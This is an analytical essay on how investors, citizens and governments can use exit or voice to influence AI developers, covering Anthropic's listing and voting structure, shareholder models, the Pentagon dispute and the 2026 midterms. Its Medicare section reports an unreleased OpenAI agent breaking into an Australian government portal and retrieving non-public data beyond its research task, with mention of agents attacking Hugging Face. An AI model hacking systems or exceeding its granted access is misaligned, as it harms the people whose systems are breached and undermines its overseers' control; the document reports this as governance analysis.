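When one investor sells shares to another, the company neither gains nor loses cash, but the sale can still affect it by lowering the share price. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors for new money, so some projects stop being worth doing. It also makes managers who own shares poorer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million shares for each of Anthropic's seven founders. According to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at just over $97. That fall cost each founder about $3.5 billion on paper.

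However, the price falls only if the new buyers need a discount. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large a discount they would need when socially conscious investors divest, or sell their shares in companies they consider harmful. These investors hold less than 2 per cent of American stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The shares they avoid rise and fall largely together with the shares they keep, so other investors will readily swap one for the other. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment changes the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. They think socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

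On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised, 0.44 basis points is about $3.6 million a year. The company's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business interview *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk said that a trade group's much more generous count of ethical investors would raise the estimate to 8 basis points, or about $65 million a year.

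Berk and van Binsbergen also found that joining or leaving a leading index of socially responsible shares had little effect on companies' share prices. Neither result comes from AI companies. A single AI developer may be harder to replace in a portfolio than a broad group of companies, so divestment might affect it more. But even an effect a hundred times larger than the main estimate would cost Anthropic only about $360 million a year.

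Divestment can also weaken voice. An investor who sells because she cares about the harm a company does will probably sell to someone who cares less, and the buyer gets her vote.

### Why voting can work when divestment doesn't

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a formal model. Each company causes harm worth h to the public unless it pays d to prevent it. Everyone knows both amounts. Some investors are socially responsible, meaning they give other people's gains and losses a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. An investor whose λ is 0.01 will give up $1 if other people gain more than $100 in total.

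Suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote on whether the company should prevent the harm, and each votes for the outcome she wants. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company loses sd if it pays. Other people gain h but lose the rest of the cost, so she votes to prevent the harm if

λ[h − (1 − s)d] > sd.

If she spreads her money over many companies, s is tiny and so is her own loss. She then votes to prevent the harm whenever h is greater than d, as long as λ is above zero. A planner who wanted the best result for everyone would use the same test. The company therefore does what is best for society if most of its investors care even slightly about other people.

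Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont's decision in 1984 to release a toxic chemical called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented harm later estimated at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20 per cent of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. In the model, the family would have preferred pollution if it valued a dollar of harm to other people at less than about one cent of its own money. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents, so almost anyone who cared at all about the river would have voted to burn the chemical. The economists had no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

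Anthropic's founders are closer to the Bronfmans' position than to the small investor's. Each owns a little under 2 per cent of the company, so a precaution that reduced its value by $10 billion would cost each founder about $180 million, and the small investor about $100. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they no longer think of that money as theirs, the loss falls to about $37 million each.

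A shareholder vote works much like a tax, because every shareholder bears the cost if the majority decides to prevent the harm. An investor who divests bears a cost that others avoid, because she holds only companies that have paid to prevent harm. These companies earn less, while investors with no scruples buy the more profitable shares at the same price. If every company faced the same costs as DuPont, nobody would divest unless some investors valued a stranger's dollar at more than about four cents.

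Even when many investors divest, the result depends on how readily others buy. In the model, companies prevent harm only if doing so supports their share price. Let μ be the fraction of investors who divest, and let K measure investors' appetite for cheaper shares. If share prices fell by d, investors would together want to hold K more companies' worth of shares. Out of 100 companies, the number that prevent the harm is 100μ − Kμ(1 − μ), or none if this is negative. The table applies the formula to two invented values of K.

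| Investors who divest | Companies that prevent the harm if K is 50 | If K is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 0 |
| 40% | 28 | 0 |
| 60% | 48 | 12 |
| 80% | 72 | 48 |

When K is 200, no company changes until more than half of all investors have divested. Berk and van Binsbergen's evidence suggests that real stock markets have many eager buyers.

Voting loses its advantage if most investors care only about money, because they will vote against any costly precaution. Divestment by a committed minority may still change a few companies. But it can also make companies spend more on preventing harm than the harm would have cost, because the people who decide to divest don't bear the whole cost.

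The model takes people's values as given, so it leaves out any effect divestment campaigns may have on public opinion. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns attract press coverage each time a famous institution joins, while a shareholder vote makes news at most twice. They also cite a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found that divestment during apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies, though this doesn't rule out a political effect.

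Two assumptions fit AI badly. Investors disagree widely about how much harm a frontier model might do, so they can't simply compare h with d. And if one developer slows down while its rivals carry on, much of the danger may remain, so the benefit of one company's restraint could be small even if the danger is very large. Voting on every company at once might help, since Broccardo and colleagues find that diversified investors would then still vote for the best outcome. But this result assumes that shareholders have enough votes to win.

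### When a large shareholder threatens to sell

Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, are more optimistic about exit because they consider one large shareholder who knows more about the company than the market does. If she sells, other investors suspect bad news and the price falls. A manager whose pay depends on the share price therefore has a reason to keep her from selling.

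Suppose a manager owns $100 million of his company's shares and would gain $4 million personally from a wasteful project that lowers the company's value by 5 per cent. If the market learned of the waste only after he had sold his shares, he would come out ahead. But if a large shareholder would notice and sell at once, the price would fall before he could sell, and he would lose $5 million on his shares, more than the $4 million he gained. Her threat to sell is credible because she would rather sell than keep shares she knows are overpriced.

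The investors in this model want only a higher return. Their threat to sell discourages waste but not profitable conduct that is harmful, and it could even discourage an expensive safety measure. Admati and Pfleiderer also find that giving the shareholder more private information doesn't always make her threat more effective. Dasgupta, in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, adds that the threat is less credible when the large shareholders are money managers competing for clients' capital.

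Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, so a large sale by either would probably alarm other investors. But both also rent computers to Anthropic, so they have more reason to object if it trains fewer models than if it trains them too fast.

### Who can vote at AI companies

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1 per cent. The founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that the founders' votes count on shareholder proposals as well as in elections for some directors.

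Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive but can replace the directors who could. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

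OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove directors, so outside investors can own most of the shares without choosing the board. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have long been publicly traded, but their founders hold special shares with ten votes each. These shares have given Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Alphabet.

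Such shares also make it hard to judge from a vote how other investors feel about a proposal. Suppose a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares and has ten votes for each, while every other share has one vote. He has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent. If he opposes a proposal to report on the risks of the company's AI, and the holders of 60 per cent of the other shares support it, the official result is 24 per cent in favour, which newspapers would report as a heavy defeat.

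Shareholder proposals have done better at American companies in general. Broccardo and colleagues report that the share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 20 per cent in the first half of 2021. A majority vote doesn't guarantee that a company will change, but Broccardo and colleagues also cite evidence that companies reduced toxic pollution after activist investors targeted them with proposals. At a company whose founder has a majority of the votes, a proposal can't pass without the founder's support.

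For years, Meta's managers resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. These shareholders may have been right about investors' financial interests as well as children's safety, but they didn't have the votes to make Meta act earlier.

A serious argument for founder control is that, without it, a bidder who cares only about profit can buy a responsible company and abandon its precautions. Even shareholders who dislike the plan will sell if the price is good, because each owns too few shares to stop the deal. The founders' 50.1 per cent protects Anthropic from such a takeover, but it also protects the founders if they abandon the precautions themselves.

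The trust is supposed to guard against that, but outsiders have little control over it. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders could sue the trustees. The chapter notes that shareholders might sue over a decision that cost them money but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy. Members of the public affected by that strategy can't sue under public benefit corporation law.

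When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave its employees extra voting power through shares with ten votes each. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests this as a model for AI developers, but warns that highly paid employees may not act in the public interest. Anthropic gives its employees a special class of share that carries votes only on limited matters.

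### The investors in OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power when its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its charitable purpose, not to investors. OpenAI had capped investors' profits and advised them to think of any investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had invested $10 billion earlier that year but couldn't vote to replace the directors.

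Microsoft nevertheless helped reverse the decision within days by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees. In Clark and colleagues' terms, it had a good alternative, employing the same people itself, and OpenAI depended on it for computing power. Microsoft could also act alone and quickly, whereas small shareholders have to persuade thousands of others to vote with them. Most of the replacement directors came from senior positions in government and technology.

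Microsoft's influence is hard to separate from the employees', but it was able to help them without having a vote. A developer that gives its investors few votes may still have to listen to those that supply its computing power.

Anthropic has several investors of this kind. Besides its public sale, it raised $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which sell chips, make them or rent out computers that use them. Its rules include a class of share for strategic partners that carries no general voting rights, but a supplier could still threaten to delay a delivery or end a contract.

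### What a stock-market listing changes

Private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares, so an unhappy investor may be unable to leave. Listed shares are easier to sell, though most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing. The founders, and anyone with more than 0.5 per cent, must wait up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, but may have to wait until May 2027 to sell the rest. After that, an employee who wants to resign in protest would have less reason to worry about being stuck with shares she can't sell.

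A listing also brings in investors with no previous connection to the company. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The company could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares and couldn't sell them over a disagreement about safety, so they would have only voice. People who save through such funds could move to one that votes differently. Broccardo and colleagues expect switching funds to work better than selling shares, because it transfers votes to the new fund, but at Anthropic those votes couldn't defeat the founders.

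Investors have most influence when a company needs new money from them. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and received roughly another $105 billion from the listing and the private sale. Together, these are more than three times the $69.8 billion of its commitments due within a year, so for now its managers can disappoint investors without running short of money. They may have less freedom later, because more than $800 billion of commitments fall due after that, and the company will have to raise more money if revenue doesn't grow fast enough to pay for them.

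Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to fund a profitable company achieves much, since other investors will step in. That may be less true when a company needs $80 billion at a time, because few investors can replace a large one that refuses. But Anthropic had no trouble finding investors in November, when it sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above the price range it had first proposed.

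OpenAI had not listed by then. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, as fears about AI safety grew, he said the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready in 2027. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reported that the company was seeking about $30 billion from SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and other existing investors, partly in case the listing slipped further. OpenAI doesn't need to raise money from the public as long as a few investors will provide sums like this privately.

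### Investors who want faster development

Investors can discipline a developer for being too cautious. Anthropic has warned them that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities, at a cost to shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares for this reason. That would penalize the company for a policy meant to protect the public. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its plans to become a public benefit corporation under pressure from investors.

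On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The promise is more believable because the founders have enough votes to defeat shareholders who want faster releases, but those votes also prevent shareholders who want more caution from holding him to it.

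Diversified investors have a selfish reason to want caution. If an AI system damaged other companies, an investor who also owned shares in those companies would bear part of the loss. She would also lose less than Anthropic's founders if Anthropic slowed down and lost customers to Google, since she would own shares in Google too. But she might equally expect faster AI development to raise the value of everything she owns, and so press for speed even though people with no investments would share the risk.

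## Citizens and governments facing AI developers and states that use AI

If an AI developer's systems harm people who have no dealings with it, those people can only use voice, usually through a government. Australians were in this position in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

### The Medicare breach

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. OpenAI asked an unreleased agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence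 that the agent had read patients' records, and ministers called the direct harm minor.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
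| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the message a day and a half later. The government also caused delays. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach, and another five before the public did. In the meantime, a senior official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

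People can't complain about something they don't know about. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email. He apologized and said the company had waited to understand the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman declined to appear.

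### What the Australian complaints achieved

OpenAI did change its behavior. Kwon promised that the company would notify victims even when it had only partial information, and said it now monitored models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had just told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Australian anger probably contributed to the faster notice, since Kwon presented it as a lesson from this case. It probably contributed less to the monitoring, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of similar incidents.

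The government's response is still mostly a plan. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose findings it did not publish. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. The review also suggested exploring a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Albanese went further, saying reporting would be mandatory and a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The bill is due in parliament in 2027.

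No one has penalized OpenAI for the breach itself. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government had decided in July, before it knew about the breach, to legislate national AI standards, so the breach seems to have strengthened an existing plan.

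Australians had no exit option, but OpenAI still had reasons to listen to their government. A parliament can pass laws that cost a company money, as a continuing protest can. OpenAI also wanted something from Australia. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that the government had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models. A small country that had nothing similar to offer might have received the same email but no visit from a senior executive.

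The government hopes the companies will train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give it more influence over them. This hope also gives it a reason not to be too harsh with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report breaches, so imposing one would be a weak test of whether the government can discipline them. The proposed criminal offence would be a stronger test, because the companies have more reason to resist it.

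### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI developers are also members of a state and can object to what it does. The most important case so far began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

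In February 2026 negotiations failed and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, describes the label as more commonly associated with foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the label official on 3 March. Military contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

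An unhappy customer normally stops buying, and the Pentagon could have done that. Even if it had been due to pay for the whole contract within a year, the contract was worth only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. The label hurt Anthropic more because it made other customers leave too. Unlike a private buyer, a state can order its suppliers to boycott a company it has quarrelled with, so refusing a state's terms is much more expensive than refusing anyone else's.

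Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government under the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. She found no sign that Anthropic would do this and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

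On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Claude might refuse to work when soldiers' lives depended on it, and did not think this law required hostile intent. The government had evidence that Claude had declined some requests and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

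Some of the evidence was fairly thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about free speech. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the contract terms. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier can lose its military business for refusing terms it objects to, even though it may say what it likes about military AI.

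Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

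Neither side has made the other back down. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and still had a record stock-market listing, perhaps helped by the consumers who switched to Claude during the dispute. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours, so it didn't need Anthropic enough to give way. Clark and colleagues would call the Pentagon autonomous in relation to any one developer. It might become dependent if all the leading developers refused the same terms, but each has a strong incentive to take a contract that another turns down.

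### Whether a developer could leave the United States

A company that objects to its government's conduct might consider moving abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could block such a move without asking Congress. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models to escape American control, and Redwood Research thinks existing law can block most of this.

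The argument is strongest for chips. American export controls apply when someone ships a controlled item out of the country, even if the owner stays the same, and the executive can add items and destinations to the list. The export control law exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need millions. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from American companies, which would also have to obey the order.

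A developer could try to rent or build data centres abroad instead. Redwood Research replies that the US government could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to chip manufacturers that supplied the developer. This is plausible, since the US has already pressed allies to restrict chip sales to China. But it depends on foreign governments and companies giving in, so it is less certain to work than stopping a shipment at an American port.

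The legal case for freezing a developer's money is weaker. Redwood Research relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign interest once he has declared an emergency. The emergency must involve an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. A company that wants to leave because of American politics doesn't obviously fit, though presidents have interpreted the requirement broadly and judges have rarely questioned them. The Supreme Court's ruling against President Trump's tariffs is less of an obstacle because, as Redwood Research points out, tariffs are taxes, whereas IEEPA was written to let presidents block transactions.

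The argument overlooks an exemption in IEEPA, which does not let the president restrict the export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that its models' trained parameters are information, so the government would probably do better to put them under export controls, which the exemption largely does not affect. The government could not easily stop engineers from emigrating, although it could prosecute those who took controlled technology with them.

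Redwood Research's conclusion therefore holds up fairly well for a sudden move by a whole company, even if one of the legal steps fails. A slow move, through new offices and data centres in friendly countries, would be harder to stop because no single step would look like a departure. The political assumption that the government would use such powers against an American developer looks sound, since in June it had already ordered Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from foreigners, as Information Age's *Call to action* mentions.

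If a developer can't leave the United States, it can't fend off regulation by threatening to leave. That may help Americans who want stricter rules, but it also leaves the developer with less protection from a government that wants to misuse its models. Other governments have less power over a developer, because it could stop selling its models in Australia, or move its headquarters from California to Texas, at a small fraction of the cost of leaving the United States.

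### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Schoppa expects people who can't leave to organize, and the AI industry has organized with a great deal of money. Much of that money went into the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The two main networks of AI super PACs had opposite aims. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the results when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

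| Network | Prominent funders | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won more often, but mostly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A fund that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would have a success rate of 83 per cent without having changed any result. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks only at competitive races and counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' funds together. The funds' side lost nine of the twelve races that had a result by the morning after the election. The funds had spent $74.7 million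 on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about the competitive races.

Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First had spent $15 million to help him, so the side that spent more lost there too.

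In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the examples of Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both campaigned on voters' unease about the many data centres being built in their states.

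It is hard to know how many votes the issue moved. Democrats did well in most of the country, including where data centres were not prominent, and a voter who already disliked the government could truthfully tell a pollster that AI was a major factor. A better test would compare the change in votes near proposed data centres with the change in similar districts without them.

Local opponents of data centres have leverage that most voters lack, because a developer needs land, electricity and usually permission from local officials, and residents can withhold some of these. But the developer can build elsewhere, so a town that refuses a data centre may protect its own water and electricity supply without slowing the industry. Opponents would have to win in many places at once, or persuade a state government to act, to leave developers short of sites.

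### Rules and promises

The strongest American rules on frontier developers came before the midterms. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Voters did reward some of the people behind such laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's broader AI law, will enter the House of Representatives.

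These laws require reports of only a narrow range of incidents. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and events that make a catastrophe more likely, so it probably wouldn't have required a report of the Medicare breach. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California rather than to Australians.

The table separates rules from plans as they stood at the start of December 2026.

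| Development | Status |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Australian AI regulator and mandatory incident reports | Announced; bill due in 2027 |
| Federal protection for AI whistleblowers | Bill pending |
| Investigations of technology companies by the new Congress | Promised by individual Democrats |

The new members of Congress take office in January. To pass a law restricting AI, they would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his agreement, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many. If the Australian inquiry is a guide, hearings can produce apologies, information and better notice of accidents. They are less likely to make a company give up something valuable unless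 legislation might follow.

Voicing discontent can still have an effect before it leads to legislation. Albanese cited the American midterms as evidence that AI companies need public support. Brockman and his wife had given around $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns, by the time he reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future in September. There is no public evidence that the QuitGPT boycott changed his mind.

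### The forecast that rulers will need people less

Voters could remove legislators in November because enough officials, judges and soldiers would insist on respecting the result. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could weaken this kind of protection. "The Intelligence Curse", by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that a government or company that gets its income from AI will lose its incentive to invest in people, much as oil revenue may free rulers from depending on taxpayers. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without them.

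Both forecasts make roughly the same three assumptions. The first is that AI will become cheaper and better than people at nearly all the work that brings in money or keeps a state running, including the work of officials and soldiers. The second is that governments and companies treat people well largely because they need them. The third is that elections, courts and other institutions will be too weak to protect people once they are no longer needed.

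Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers emigrate or strike for a year, it loses $8 billion, or 8 per cent of its income. Later it raises $200 billion, with only $20 billion from taxes on wages and most of the rest from AI companies. The same action now costs it $2 billion, or 1 per cent. The government depends less on its workers, which in Clark and colleagues' model means a much lower L, the value it gets from citizens' loyalty.

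The two works differ over what drives the change. Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of powerful people, who would have less reason to share wealth or influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the change could happen even if no one is selfish. A company or state that keeps people in charge for their own sake could fall behind rivals that hand decisions to AI, so even well-meaning leaders would feel pressure to do so too. They also think the effects would reinforce one another. People who lose their economic power would have less money to spend on politics, and with less political influence they would find it harder to protect their remaining income. Eventually, the leaders might lose control too.

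### Replies to the forecast

The first reply is that most rich democracies would already have strong institutions when AI revenue arrived, as Norway did when its oil money arrived. However, oil replaced some of Norway's tax revenue, but the state still needs Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country. Even if there were no oil curse at all, that would not show that democracy can survive the automation of the state.

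Another reply is that governments already listen to people whose work they don't need. Politicians in democracies court pensioners, most of whom have stopped working, because pensioners vote. Votes therefore give people influence even when their work isn't needed, but a vote binds a ruler only if other people will enforce it. Elections depend heavily on officials who refuse to falsify a count and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that had automated both jobs would not need their consent.

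A soldier can refuse an order, but an AI system refuses only if its developer has built it to and the state agrees to use such a system. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted a model without the company's two restrictions, and the D.C. Circuit accepted possible refusal as a reason to exclude Claude. Commanders have a good argument that equipment should work when they need it. But if states apply the same argument to systems that replace officials and police, they will remove a check that has sometimes stopped rulers from using force against their own people.

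Economists might doubt that people will become dispensable. Even if AI is better at every task, computing power is limited, so it may be most profitable to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Customers may also prefer human nurses or teachers. But this argument guarantees only that some work will remain, not that it will be well paid. If a machine can do a job for $1 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more, and a government could collect very little tax from such wages.

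A more hopeful reply is that AI could make societies so rich that looking after everyone would cost rulers almost nothing. Some oil monarchies provide generous services to their citizens while giving them little say in government. These citizens may live well, but they have no way to correct a ruler who changes his mind. Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people economically important by spreading control of AI widely and favouring tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them. They also want stronger democratic institutions. Their economic proposals would work only if workers using these tools stayed competitive with full automation, which is doubtful if the forecast is right.

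### What would show it happening

The midterms are weak evidence against the forecast, which is about what happens once governments depend less on people for taxes and soldiers. Voters defeated many candidates whom rich AI investors supported, but governments in 2026 still get most of their taxes and almost all of their soldiers from people.

Researchers could begin by tracking how much governments depend on their citizens. Useful measures would include the share of government revenue that comes from wages and ordinary consumption, and the number of people whose cooperation a state needs to collect taxes, count votes or put down a protest. A decline in dependence would not prove the forecast, since a government might keep serving its citizens out of principle or habit. Researchers would also have to find that governments became less responsive afterwards, and most so where dependence had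 fallen furthest.

Researchers could test the forecast on particular groups before whole countries. If AI replaced most junior officials in one state but not in its neighbour, the forecast implies that the first government would become less willing to grant officials' demands, even if those officials had just as many votes. Cuts to school spending may be another early sign, because governments pay for schools partly to get productive workers. Such cuts might only reflect fewer children, so the comparison should use spending per pupil in countries with similar budgets.

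A strike would be a more direct test. In 2026 a long strike by tax collectors, air-traffic controllers or police would force almost any government to negotiate. If a government could use AI to keep those services running until the strikers gave up, its officials would have lost their leverage. Citizens who relied on those officials to refuse unlawful orders would also have lost some leverage.

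## Controlled experiments on complaining and on AI assistants

It is hard to tell what decided a real strike or boycott because many things happen at once. In an experiment on exit and voice, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as how hard it is to leave. Other researchers have begun to test AI assistants, the chatbots that people may consult before they cancel a subscription or write a complaint.

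### Varying the chance to leave

An easy exit may discourage complaints but also make them more effective, so an experiment should separately record how often people complain and how often complaining works.

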